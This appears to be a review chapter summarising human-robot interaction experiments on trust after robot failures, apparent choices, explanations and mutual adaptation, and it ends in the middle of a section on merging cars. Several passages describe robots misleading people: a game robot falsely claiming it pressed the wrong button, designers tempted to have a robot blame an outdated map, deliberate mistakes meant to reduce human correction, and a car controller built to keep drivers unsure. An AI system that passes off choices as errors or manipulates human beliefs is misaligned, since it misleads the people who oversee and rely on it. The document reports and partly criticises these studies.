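The robot in the videos never acknowledged a failure. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied what happens when one does. They had 54 people work with a real robot on six tangram puzzles, taking turns to place pieces on a printed outline. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, in one of three ways:

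- **Freezing:** it stopped for 15 seconds while holding a piece, then carried on.
- **Planning failure:** it put a small triangle in the space meant for the parallelogram.
- **Grasping failure:** it did not close its gripper fully, and went through the motions of placing a piece that it was not holding.

The 36 participants who saw all three failures ranked planning and grasping failures as about equally severe, and both as more severe than freezing. In the betting study, freezing lowered people's confidence in the robot more than any mistake did, probably because that robot gave up and left the bottle on the table, whereas the robot with the puzzles finished its move. When the robot in the betting study froze and then threw away the bottle, people's confidence rose. People seem to care more about the outcome than the type of failure.

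Tabatabaei and colleagues also varied what the robot did after a failure. It either carried on as if nothing had happened, admitted that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any repairs, or said exactly what had gone wrong, apologised and fixed it. After planning and grasping failures, people trusted the robot significantly more when it made either kind of admission than when it said nothing, and the two kinds did not differ significantly. After freezing, neither kind of admission significantly affected trust. The researchers suggest that mentioning a pause might backfire, because people might otherwise take it for normal processing time.

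This evidence suggests that a robot should acknowledge a failure when people are likely to notice it and something still needs fixing. If the robot cannot fix the problem, asking for help may work nearly as well, although reactions were mixed. One participant was happy to help, while another thought the robot should have tried to fix the problem itself.

The experiment does not show which part of the robot's response helped, because every admission came with an apology and either a repair or an offer to let the person make one. The researchers had also told participants that the robot could sometimes detect its own mistakes, which may have made silence seem worse. On the trust questionnaire, participants rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot was, so it measured their views of the robot's ability, not of its objective.

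An admission could still affect what objective people infer. If the robot says that it put a piece in the wrong place, people have less reason to think that it was following its own plan. But this only works when the robot can detect the error, and a robot with the wrong objective may not detect one because its action met that objective.

### What makes a wrong objective visible

People then have to notice the problem themselves, which is easier when the result looks very different from what they asked for. In the betting study, about 11 of the 26 people who saw only the thermos go into the trash misjudged the outcome, compared with about 8 of the other 300 participants.

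The robot's movements may not help people much in noticing the mistake, because a robot that adjusts its reach would look skilled to an onlooker even if it went for the wrong object. In nine of their trials, Chen and colleagues swapped the objects' positions and also shifted them slightly. Each time, the robot adjusted its reach to the new position but went for the wrong object.

People also need to know what the robot is supposed to do. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university corridor for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. The robot sometimes left out the capsule or the cup, or failed to press the button. People often reacted, talking during 49 percent of the errors and laughing during 35 percent, although they also talked and laughed at other times. Anyone who knows how a coffee machine works can spot a missing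 cup. But if the robot had made a dark roast for someone who had ordered a medium one, a bystander would have seen nothing wrong, and the customer might not have known until tasting it.

People who are unsure of the right answer may doubt themselves. One participant in the 2026 tangram study said the planning failure "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong".

*Gazing at Failure* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2025), an earlier experiment with 27 people, suggests that people may not look to the robot for an explanation either. It tracked participants' eyes while a robot either froze or put a piece in the wrong place and then moved it to the right one. Participants shifted their gaze more often during both failures than during normal turns, but the failures also lasted at least 15 seconds longer, so participants had more time to look around. They looked at the robot's face and torso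 more often only when it froze. Some occasionally missed what the robot was doing because they were planning where to put their own next piece.

Repetition can help people notice, because a single odd result is easy to dismiss as an accident. In the 2026 study, 18 people saw the same failure three times, while the other 36 saw three different ones. After the second failure, those who had seen the same one twice rated the robot as more intelligent than the others did, but this difference had disappeared by the third. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups at any point. The researchers suggest that a repeated failure looks like a problem with one part of the robot, whereas different failures make the whole robot seem unreliable.

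But a person who sees a robot repeat its behaviour in unchanged circumstances cannot tell whether it has a fault or another objective, as the example of the stuck route planner showed. Repeated success is ambiguous too. In the betting study, a robot that threw away the bottle whatever anyone asked for would have produced the same two final videos. Somebody would have had to ask it to throw away the stapler to find out whether it was following the instruction.

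## Does an apparent choice damage trust more than an error does?

The robot arm that threw away a thermos gave no reason, and nobody benefited. Harmful behaviour can look more deliberate when somebody clearly benefits or the robot says it made a choice. For example, the delivery robot might tell a nurse who has had to step aside that the pharmacy was waiting. Several experiments, most of them games, have compared apparent choices with errors that do the same harm.

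### A weak sensor or a faster route

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, studied a deliberate trade-off between speed and safety. Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, each carried out two virtual military missions as scouts. They had to search an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible, knowing that they might walk into explosives. A partner with an explosives sensor led the way. The partner was a four-legged robot for half of the students and a human soldier for the other half. Both appeared only as characters on a screen, and an experimenter secretly steered the robot from another room.

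Early in each mission, the partner guided the student safely round an explosive. After its next instruction, another exploded a few metres ahead of them, startling but harmless. In one mission, the partner explained that it had failed to advise the student correctly because "my sensor was too weak to detect the explosive". In the other, it explained that it had advised the quickest route because "we were losing time". Both times it added that it knew it had exposed the student to danger. The order of the two explanations varied between students.

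Students rated their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity on a five-point scale before the explosion, just after it, and again after the explanation.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
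| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Benevolence returned to its starting level after the error explanation but fell further after the choice explanation, leaving a gap of 1.1 points. Integrity recovered almost completely after the error explanation and hardly moved after the choice explanation. Ability recovered somewhat after both.

The partner in this experiment favoured speed for the sake of the mission and gained nothing for itself. Earlier experiments had mostly used robots that were greedy or broke promises, but Kox and colleagues expect real robots to cause harm more often by putting a group's goal before one person's interests, so they designed the partner to do that. The fall in benevolence ratings was still reasonable, because the questionnaire asked whether the partner would act in the student's best interest, and the partner had just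 admitted to putting something else first.

It is less obvious why integrity did not recover, since the partner had broken no explicit promise. Kox and colleagues suggest that students may have felt misled because they learned only halfway through the mission that their safety was not the partner's top priority.

The ability ratings are the hardest to justify. They rose after students heard that the sensor was too weak to detect the explosive, even though such a sensor will probably miss the next one too. The researchers suggest two reasons. "I failed to advise you correctly" may have worked as an apology and made the partner seem aware of its own limits. Some students also blamed the sensor instead of the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. A third possibility is that ratings recovered simply because the mission continued without another explosion. The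 experiment cannot rule this out because every partner gave an explanation.

The passage of time cannot explain why benevolence rose after one explanation and fell after the other. But the wording might explain part of the difference, because the partner admitted a failure only in the error explanation. Students might have forgiven the partner more readily if it had said that choosing the faster route was wrong.

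Students liked the partner less after the choice explanation. They were also somewhat less willing to take the robot on another mission (2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.2 after the error explanation), but the difference was not significant across human and robot partners. They were told to stay close to their partner throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have stopped following it. Soldiers might have reacted differently, since their training may teach them to put the mission first.

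### Does it matter that the partner is a robot?

The human and robot partners received very similar ratings. After the choice explanation, for example, both averaged 2.7 for benevolence. But each group had only 22 people, and the margin of error for the benevolence comparison is about 0.6 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The two partners may also have seemed too alike, since students rated the human only 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness and the robot 2.2.

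Kox and colleagues had expected a difference, partly because of earlier work by Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues (2024). In *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context*, ability violations reduced people's positive feelings more when a robot committed them than when a human did, while benevolence and integrity violations reduced those feelings more when a human committed them. These results concern feelings, which may not change in the same way as judgements of trustworthiness.

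### The same loss, with and without a winner

Rezaei Khavas and colleagues devised a search game in which the robot gives no explanation and people must judge it by what it collects. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes the rules. A player and a robot search for targets over ten rounds, and each target changes the scores as follows.

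| Target the robot collects | Team's score | Robot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 |

The player cannot see the robot while it searches. At the end of each round, the player decides whether to add the robot's result to the team's score, and only then learns what the robot collected. The decision therefore depends on how the robot behaved in earlier rounds.

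Red circles and pink triangles lower the team's score by the same amount, so only the implied objective differs. Inverse planning suggests players will think a robot that keeps collecting red circles is probably mistaking them for something else, since nobody benefits from them. Collecting pink triangles would instead suggest that the robot is trying to raise its own score, because they add to it.

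Rezaei Khavas and colleagues reported in 2024 that, among 100 participants, the selfish pattern reduced trust more than errors that lowered the team's score by the same amount. Someone who cared only about the team's score would have no reason to prefer one of these robots to the other, unless they thought one was more likely to improve.

Nagy (2023) found a similar result with a related game in *Trust in human-robot collaboration*. People searched a maze for coins while a robot searched elsewhere, then the person and the robot each chose whether to share their coins with the team or keep them. The game multiplied the two contributions, so a player who shared earned nothing if the robot contributed nothing. One robot always shared but stopped finding coins, while another found up to five in a round and kept them.

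The robot that kept its coins did more damage to moral trust, meaning trust in its honesty and goodwill, and to people's willingness to work with it again. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern.

However, people trusted the selfish robot's performance no more than that of the robot that found nothing, even though the selfish robot was clearly better at finding coins. This may be because the questionnaire's performance questions covered dependability as well as skill, and a teammate that keeps everything it finds is not very dependable.

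### An experiment that found little difference

Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, got a different result with real money. They gave each of 44 people $50, from which they could lend up to $13 per round to a partner. The partner, either a small humanoid robot or a person, ran through a virtual maze collecting valuable boxes and then sent some money back. In the third and fourth of five rounds, it let the lender down in one of three ways:

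- it ran into buildings and searched places that had no boxes (ability)
- it mostly collected red boxes, whose earnings only it could keep (benevolence)
- it collected boxes as well as before but sent back less than it had promised (integrity)

Lenders got the same amount back in all three cases. As expected, they rated the partner's ability lowest when it ran badly. But their ratings of its benevolence and integrity did not differ significantly between the three violations, so they seemed to find a clumsy partner about as uncaring as one that filled up on red boxes. The amount they lent did not differ significantly either.

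Alarcon and colleagues warn that the study was too small to be conclusive, because three violations and two kinds of partner left only about seven people in each combination. They also suggest that the reason for a loss may matter less in a game that depends so heavily on the runner's performance. A very similar contrast did produce a difference in the search game, which had a larger sample, so that result deserves more weight.

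Alarcon and colleagues' result shows that people can lower their opinion of a partner's benevolence without any sign of a selfish motive. This also happened on the military missions, where ratings of the partner's benevolence fell by 0.8 points after the explosion, before the partner had explained anything. Researchers who measure benevolence only after a robot's apparent choice could easily attribute the whole fall to that choice, even though an error alone would have caused part of it.

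### A broken promise

Students in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* could only rate their partner, but participants in *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) could retaliate. In that study, 82 people played a ten-round game against Echo, a small humanoid robot, in which both players shot at asteroids for points. Players sometimes received a power-up that could either destroy every asteroid on the screen or immobilise their opponent for 15 seconds.

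Before the third round, Echo promised not to immobilise the participant, but then did so. It immediately exclaimed either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" or "Yes! You're immobilized!", which made the same act look like a failure of either ability or integrity. After the round, it either apologised or denied pressing the button.

Participants received their own power-up in the next round. Taking revenge by immobilising Echo earned them about 58 points on average, compared with about 90 for destroying the asteroids. The table shows how many immobilised Echo at this first opportunity.

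| Echo's first reaction | Echo then apologised | Echo then denied it |
|---|---|---|
| "I hit the wrong button!" | 14% | 29% |
| "You're immobilized!" | 30% | 60% |

Overall, 45 percent of people retaliated when Echo had seemed to break its promise on purpose, compared with 21 percent when it had said it pressed the wrong button. Denial had a similar effect, raising retaliation from 22 to 44 percent. Participants often said they had chosen power-ups strategically, but many of those who retaliated also mentioned revenge. One wrote, "I wanted to get Echo back for lying to me."

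The effect of the apparent motive soon faded. When people received two more power-ups, in the sixth and ninth rounds, those who had heard Echo gloat were not significantly more likely to immobilise it than those who had heard it blame the button.

Trust ratings at the end of the game did not match the pattern of retaliation. Trust was highest, at 3.54 on a seven-point scale, when Echo said it had pressed the wrong button and apologised. It was significantly lower when Echo said it had pressed the wrong button but then denied pressing it (2.73), and when it gloated and then apologised (2.88). People who heard Echo gloat and then deny everything had retaliated most, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of any other group. Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was an immediate reaction, while the questionnaire captured a more considered judgement.

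Twenty participants said that they had themselves promised not to immobilise Echo. Although Echo broke its side of the agreement, 90 percent of them never immobilised it, compared with only 52 percent of the other participants. Since participants chose whether to promise, this difference may just mean that trusting people are more likely both to make promises and to keep them.

A broken promise may count for more than pressing the wrong button because people treat evidence about integrity and competence differently, as research cited by Sebo and colleagues suggests. A mathematician who makes a mistake in simple addition can still seem brilliant, but one instance of cheating can define a student's reputation.

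This asymmetry can be rational. Suppose somebody is 90 percent sure that a partner is skilled and 90 percent sure that it is honest. They expect skilled partners to make a serious error 20 percent of the time and unskilled ones 40 percent, so one error raises the probability that the partner is unskilled from 10 to 18 percent. They expect honest partners to break a promise 2 percent of the time and dishonest ones 40 percent, so one broken promise raises the probability that the partner is dishonest from 10 to 69 percent. The broken promise is much stronger evidence because honest partners so rarely break one, whereas even skilled partners make errors.

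### A robot that helps someone else

Echo was an opponent, so people already knew that its objective was to beat them. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) studied a robot, Nao, whose job was to help. Forty people played three rounds of Space Invaders against another robot, Shutter, and earned a $1 bonus for each round they won. Nao shot down enemies for either player and said whom it was helping, but never explained why.

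In the first two-minute round, Nao helped both players equally. In each of the other two rounds, it helped only one player for one minute and both equally for the other. The favoured player was Shutter for half of the participants and the participants themselves for the other half.

People noticed the unequal help and disapproved of it. Their average rating of Nao's fairness, on a five-point scale, was 3.48 after the equal round and about 1.6 after each unequal one. When an unequal round began with favouritism, a minute of equal help afterwards did not significantly improve their ratings. Moral trust also fell, from 4.21 to about 2.6. Trust in Nao's performance fell too, although Nao never stopped shooting down enemies. The order of the rounds may have caused some of these falls, because the equal round always came first. Kox and colleagues found that people trusted the second partner they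 met less than the first, regardless of its explanation.

Participants who benefited from the favouritism also considered it unfair. They rated Nao's fairness only slightly higher than those who lost out did (2.45 compared with 1.96), and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). But they trusted Nao's performance more and tended to attribute different motives to it. Only 11 percent of their explanations of Nao's choices mentioned bias, compared with 23 percent when Shutter benefited, and they were more likely to say that Nao was adapting its strategy to the round or the score.

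Moral trust did not depend on who benefited, but this result is hard to interpret. People could mark a question as not applicable to the robot, and they did so for 41 percent of the moral questions, compared with 5 percent of the performance questions. Those who had benefited did so more often than those who had lost out (50 percent compared with 33 percent). The averages therefore leave out many people who did not think of Nao in moral terms, and benefiting from its behaviour may have made people less inclined to think of it that way.

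### Why did the wrong-task videos do so little damage?

These results seem to conflict with the betting study, in which people lost less confidence in a robot that smoothly handled the wrong object than in one that fumbled. One reason is that many people missed the error with the thermos. The others are differences in what the researchers measured, who was harmed, and whether people could tell what the robot was trying to do.

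In Kox and colleagues' study, the explanation for the explosion made a large difference to ratings of benevolence but little to ratings of ability, which were 2.8 after the choice explanation and 3.0 after the error explanation. If they had asked only about ability, they would probably have concluded that the reason for the explosion hardly mattered. The betting study did not measure benevolence. People who saw a robot throw away somebody's thermos might have thought it careless of other people's property but still expected it to put a bottle in the trash next time.

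The measure cannot fully explain the results, though, because doubts about a robot's motives can also lower bets. Nothing in the wrong-task videos suggested a conflict of interest, so people had no particular reason to think that a robot able to throw away a bottle would refuse to.

Who suffers the harm may matter too. People watching the thermos video could lose a $2 bet, but the thermos was not theirs. In the other experiments, the robot made participants lose points or money, or led them towards an explosive. Only Claure and colleagues varied who lost out, and their participants objected to favouritism even when it helped them. This suggests people can think less of a robot without being the victim. With 20 people in each group and so many unanswered moral questions, it is weak evidence that being the victim makes no difference.

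There is better evidence that the apparent motive matters. Echo's act and the harm it did were the same for everyone, yet people were twice as likely to retaliate when it gloated as when it said it had pressed the wrong button. On the military missions, too, students reacted differently to the same explosion once they had heard a reason for it. Before that, they mostly doubted their partner's competence. Their ratings of its ability had fallen by 1.8 points, about twice as much as their ratings of its benevolence or integrity. When a robot gives no explanation, people may doubt its skill without assuming that its motives are bad.

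People can infer a robot's motive even when the robot does not state it. The robot in the search game gave no reason for collecting pink triangles, but the scoring rules made its motive clear. Somebody stood to gain in every experiment where an apparent choice hurt trust more than an error did. The team stood to save time on the missions, and the robot itself stood to gain in the games. Nobody gained when the robot arm threw away a thermos, so little suggested a purpose. Participants watching Nao could see who gained but not why, and they disagreed about its motives.

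The clarity of the robot's motive therefore probably explains more of the conflict between the findings than who was harmed, and the choice of measure explains much of the rest. No single experiment has varied all three, so this is a judgement across very different tasks. If it is right, a wrong-task video would damage trust much more if the robot arm announced that it had thrown away the thermos to save itself a longer reach, though people's bets on the next attempt might hardly change.

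A nurse who has to step aside once for the delivery robot might at first doubt its navigation. If the robot explained that the pharmacy was waiting, the nurse would be more likely to doubt its concern for the ward. Its designers might be tempted to have it falsely blame an outdated map. Echo's excuse about the wrong button halved retaliation, though it was also false, because Echo was programmed to immobilise every participant. Sebo and colleagues warn that passing off a choice as a mistake can mislead people about what a robot is able and likely to do. A nurse who believed the story about the map would expect an update to solve the problem and would go on trusting the robot to put the ward first.

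## When priorities differ, who adapts to whom?

A nurse who doubts that the delivery robot prioritises the ward's needs still has to share a corridor with it. The nurse can learn to step aside, steer the robot towards the long corridor, or hope that it learns what the staff want. All three involve adaptation, a change in how the person or the robot acts in response to the other.

People may make the same change for different reasons. A nurse who steps aside may have come to agree that the medicines should arrive quickly. Another may still disagree but comply because the robot will not stop. A third may compensate by clearing the corridor before each delivery so that the robot disturbs fewer people. Counting only the robot's unobstructed trips would not distinguish these cases, and most experiments use a similar measure.

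### A robot that insists or gives way

When a robot and a person prefer different plans, the robot has to decide whether to insist on its own. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) describes a model for this decision, using the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The robot's sensors face forwards, so the pair should turn the table until the robot faces the door. Someone who does not know this may turn it the other way, and if the two push in opposite directions, the table does not move.

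In the model, a person who disagrees with the robot switches to its plan at the next step with probability α, called the person's adaptability, and otherwise keeps to their own plan. The researchers also assume that people respond only to the robot's last few actions.

The robot estimates α from what the person does when they disagree. Suppose it starts with five equally likely values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), which average 0.5. If the person sticks to their own plan, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales, and the average falls to 0.25. After a second refusal, it falls to 0.17. If the person had switched at the first disagreement, the average would have risen to 0.75. The robot then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, which usually means insisting with an adaptable person and giving way to a stubborn one.

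With the table, giving way to a stubborn person is the only way to finish the job, but when a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, the robot could simply ignore the joystick. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore penalised the robot for disagreeing. The robot earned 11 points for reaching the better of two bottles and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 points for each step in which it openly headed for a different bottle from the person. Four such steps outweighed the extra point for the better bottle. Moving straight ahead lost fewer points, because the robot could still have been going to either bottle, and it gave the robot time to see whether the person would change direction.

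Fifty-one people each used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table three times. They first said which bottle they wanted the robot to take, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice. When the robot followed the model, 12 of 16 people switched to the other bottle at least once, and 9 did so in the final round. When the robot always helped people reach the bottle they wanted, only 2 of 17 ever switched.

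People trusted the robot that followed the model more than one that always went for its own bottle (p = 0.010). Its average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5 did not differ significantly from that of the robot that always helped, although a study with groups this small could easily miss a moderate difference. The first comparison is also flawed, because the researchers did not warn the people whose robot always went for its own bottle that "the robot has a mind of its own", as they had warned the other two groups. Some of the lower trust may therefore have come from surprise.

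Also, the people who switched probably did not agree with the robot's choice. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and one was better only because the researchers had decided so. The robot's movements seem to have been the only reason participants had to change their minds.

### Asking people to switch

In the experiments described so far, the robot disagreed without speaking. To study verbal communication, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues recruited 151 people online, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The table started slightly turned in the wrong direction to encourage people to prefer the worse plan. One version of the robot could only push. Another could also give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". A third could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task". The robots spoke only when speaking seemed worthwhile given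 their estimates of the person, and they could still give way.

The researchers later tested a more assertive claim, without the words "I think", on 52 people.

| What the robot could do | People who switched to its plan |
|---|---|
| Only push | 60% |
| Push, or say "I think I know the best way" | 79% |
| Push, or say "I know the best way" | 90% |
| Push, or give a command | 100% |

The command was significantly more effective than pushing alone or saying "I think I know the best way". That claim was not significantly more effective than pushing alone, and the assertive wording was not significantly more effective than the hesitant one. The 100 percent figure includes people who switched after a single push and never heard the robot speak, so it is not the share of people who obeyed a command.

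Participants also rated the robot's trustworthiness on a five-point scale. Ratings for the robot that gave commands were equivalent, to within half a point, to those for the silent robot. The researchers could not show the same equivalence for the robot that said "I think I know the best way", and conclude that it failed to retain people's trust. That conclusion goes slightly too far, because failing to prove that two ratings are equivalent does not prove that one is lower.

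The command probably worked better because people learned from it which plan the robot was following and what they needed to do. With the claim, they had to work out the plan from how the robot pushed. The claim also raised the question of whether the robot knew best, which they could not check. One participant wrote that "he thinks that he knows better than me", and another suspected that the robot might be "programmed to oppose me". Nikolaidis and colleagues add that such a claim may seem offensive without a reason, and that people might have accepted it from a robot with some recognised authority.

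People who heard the command often supplied their own reason for it. One said that the robot "wanted to see the doorway", which was correct. Another said that "he wanted to be in control". The first person may have come to agree with the robot, while the second sounds more like a case of compliance, but the study counts both as having adapted. The table also didn't move until either the person or the robot gave in, so anyone who wanted to finish had a good reason to switch, whatever they thought of the plan.

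A fuller model would represent this difference. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), a person may compensate by responding to the robot's last action in whatever way best serves their own objective. But as they watch the robot's actions and their results, they may also adopt the robot's objective and choose responses that serve it instead. The robot can encourage this by failing on purpose, so that the person discovers what it cannot do. A robot carrying the table might let the person turn it the wrong way and then miss the door. The person would then have evidence that the robot's plan was better, and might choose it next time without being pushed to.

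### When people correct the robot

People can also make the robot change course. Many learning methods treat a physical correction as information about the right objective, and they commonly make three assumptions:

- People step in only when the robot has departed far enough from the right goal, and how far is enough does not depend on how the robot has behaved.
- People can tell whether a correction is necessary.
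- People trade off the precision of a correction against the physical effort it takes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested all three in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm and redirect it at any time. Without correction, a competent version of the robot would have succeeded in 75 percent of its attempts and an incompetent version in 25 percent. In half of the failures, the robot would have put the shape in a hole of the wrong colour (a wrong-task error), and in the rest it would have missed the holes.

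The researchers also varied how the arm moved. It took a direct path, exaggerated its movement to show early which hole it was heading for, or first moved towards holes it was not going to use. Combining these three ways of moving with two levels of competence left only ten people in each combination.

People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and therefore correct it later. When the competent robot's path was direct or legible, people stepped in with 14 to 16 percent of the path remaining, compared with 4 to 5 percent for the incompetent robot. The first assumption therefore failed, because people's tolerance depended on the robot's past performance.

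The second assumption also failed. People let through 11.3 percent of the incompetent robot's failures but only 2.8 percent of the competent robot's. They also interrupted 9.8 percent of the attempts in which the competent robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0 percent for the incompetent one. How the arm moved had no detectable effect on these errors.

The third assumption received some support. People who put more effort into a correction tended to be more precise, but the relationship was weak. It was weakest when the incompetent robot moved legibly, and significantly weaker than when the same robot took a direct path.

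The evidence on competence is stronger for these errors than for when people stepped in. The researchers compared one error rate per person, but their timing analysis treated nearly 2,000 corrections from only 60 people as independent.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected a lot of the competent robot and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, but gave the incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt. People missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second. Tiredness should produce the opposite pattern, so it is a less likely explanation, even though the incompetent robot needed three times as many corrections.

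The number of times people correct a robot is a poor guide to how much they trust it. A person may leave it alone because they expect it to succeed, or because they are waiting to see what it does. This matters for robots that treat a lack of correction as approval. By the error rates above, about a quarter of the movements that people let the incompetent robot finish would have failed, compared with about 1 percent for the competent robot. Wang and colleagues report 4 and 7 percent respectively, and warn designers to be especially wary of a lack of correction when a robot is competent, but these figures do not fit their other results.

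They also propose that a competent robot might occasionally make deliberate, harmless mistakes, so that people correct it less often when it is doing well. But in their own data, people who supervised a robot that often failed also missed more of its failures. A robot that lowered people's expectations on purpose could make its real failures harder to catch.

### A robot that learns what the person wants

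A robot can also adapt to the person, which is fairly simple when both already want the same thing. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016), 196 people split a set of on-screen tasks with virtual robots. One robot guessed which task the person was heading for and changed its plan to suit. People finished sooner with this robot, preferred it and rated it higher on measures that included trust, even when its guesses were wrong about 27 percent of the time.

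Adaptation is harder when the person and the robot weigh two goals differently. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), 24 students played a soldier searching a town for gunmen, in three missions of 40 sites each. They had 25 minutes per mission and were told to finish quickly and avoid injury. At each site, a drone reported the likelihood that a gunman was inside. A robot then recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first, and the student decided. Sending the armoured robot took about 15 seconds. Students who went in without it lost 5 points of health if a gunman was there, as one was at 23 sites in each mission. After every site, the students rated their trust in the recommendations from 0 to 100.

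Each student worked with three versions of the robot, one per mission:

- **Non-learner:** it assumed that the student weighed health and time just as it did.
- **Non-adaptive learner:** it learned the student's priorities and used them to predict what the student would do, but based its recommendations on its own.
- **Adaptive learner:** it learned the student's priorities and based its recommendations on them.

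The robot learned a student's priorities by estimating *w*, the weight they gave to health, with the remaining 1 − *w* given to time. It began with a probability for each possible value of *w* and used inverse planning to revise these probabilities after every decision. It assumed that a student with trust *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, would follow its advice with probability *t* + (1 − *t*)*q*, where *q*, which depends on *w*, is the probability that the student would have chosen the same action without advice.

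Under this formula, the robot learns much more about what a person wants from a refusal than from an acceptance. Suppose the robot thinks *w* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, the probability that a gunman is present is one half, and the student's trust is 0.5. The robot recommends going straight in. With the costs that Bhat and colleagues used in their simulations, a refusal raises the robot's probability that *w* is 0.7 from 50 to 89 percent. An acceptance raises its probability that *w* is 0.5 from 50 to only 58 percent, or to only 51 percent if the student's trust is 0.9. The formula gives acceptance less weight because people who trust the robot may follow advice that they would not have chosen for themselves.

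The robot in this experiment started with no information about people's priorities, so it treated every value of *w* as equally likely. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) compares this experiment with another, in which 30 students worked with robots that started with a good estimate based on earlier data from similar students in the same game. Those earlier students mostly cared more about health than time.

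| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No prior information (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust | 42 | 45 | 65 |
| Trust after the last site | 33 | 35 | 64 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| **Good initial estimate (30 people)** | | | |
| Average trust | 73 | 71 | 72 |
| Trust after the last site | 81 | 76 | 76 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |

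Without prior information, students trusted the adaptive learner significantly more than the non-adaptive learner or the non-learner. They also found it less frustrating and were more willing to rely on it. The non-adaptive learner did hardly better than the non-learner, so learning people's priorities made almost no difference unless the robot also acted on them.

The simulations suggest why the other two did badly. A simulated robot that gave equal weight to health and time always recommended going straight in, because a guaranteed delay outweighed a possible injury. Simulated people who cared more about health lost trust in it, especially when gunmen were common.

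When the robot began with a good estimate, all three versions gave advice that suited most students, so the adaptive learner had little to correct. Students were less willing to rely on it than on the non-learner (3.7 compared with 4.3 out of 7). The researchers suggest that its small adjustments may have made it less predictable. Different people took part in the two experiments, so comparisons are rough, but trust was higher for every robot that started with a good estimate than for the one that had to learn from nothing. The students were also alike, and a good estimate would be harder to obtain for a more varied group. *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, from the University of Michigan, gives the example of a rehabilitation robot's patients, some of whom would accept more pain for a faster recovery.

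The students followed the adaptive learner's advice more often, but the advice may not have changed their decisions. Bhat and colleagues think the drone's report usually told people enough to decide for themselves, and that they decided in much the same way whichever robot advised them. On this account, the adaptive learner came to recommend what they would have done anyway. This would also explain why the team's performance did not differ significantly between the three robots, although students felt they did better with the adaptive one.

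A robot that matches people's priorities may therefore win their trust without improving the result, and it may not win their trust at all. In one set of simulations, both the person and the robot were extremely cautious, yet trust was generally very low. The robot judged its advice by the average outcome, while the simulated person judged it by what happened at each site, so the advice looked like a waste of time whenever the armoured robot went into an empty building.

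### A car that keeps drivers guessing

When two drivers want the same space on the road, each does better if the other gives way, so either could gain from being misunderstood, unlike the students' robot. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) studied a self-driving car that repeatedly has to merge in front of the same person. If the person comes to believe the car will always give way, they can speed up and block it.

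The car's program estimates this belief as a number, φ, from 0 (the car is assertive) to 1 (the car will give way). It also estimates how the driver is currently weighing progress against safety. It then chooses its movements partly for their effect on φ, subject to a limit on the risk of a collision. The team compared three controllers:

- **Trust:** it moves so that the driver can be sure what it will do, and signals that it is accommodating.
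- **Influence:** it keeps the driver unsure, with a slight lean towards seeming assertive.
- **Adaptive:** it normally uses the trust controller, but switches to influence when fewer than 60 percent of its last five merges have succeeded, or when φ rises above 0.7. It switches back once neither is true.

Thirty people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, and met each controller in 20 merges in a row. They then rated it on a seven-point scale. The table gives the median ratings.

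| Controller | Trusted it to behave safely | Felt comfortable | Felt tense or uneasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Influence | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

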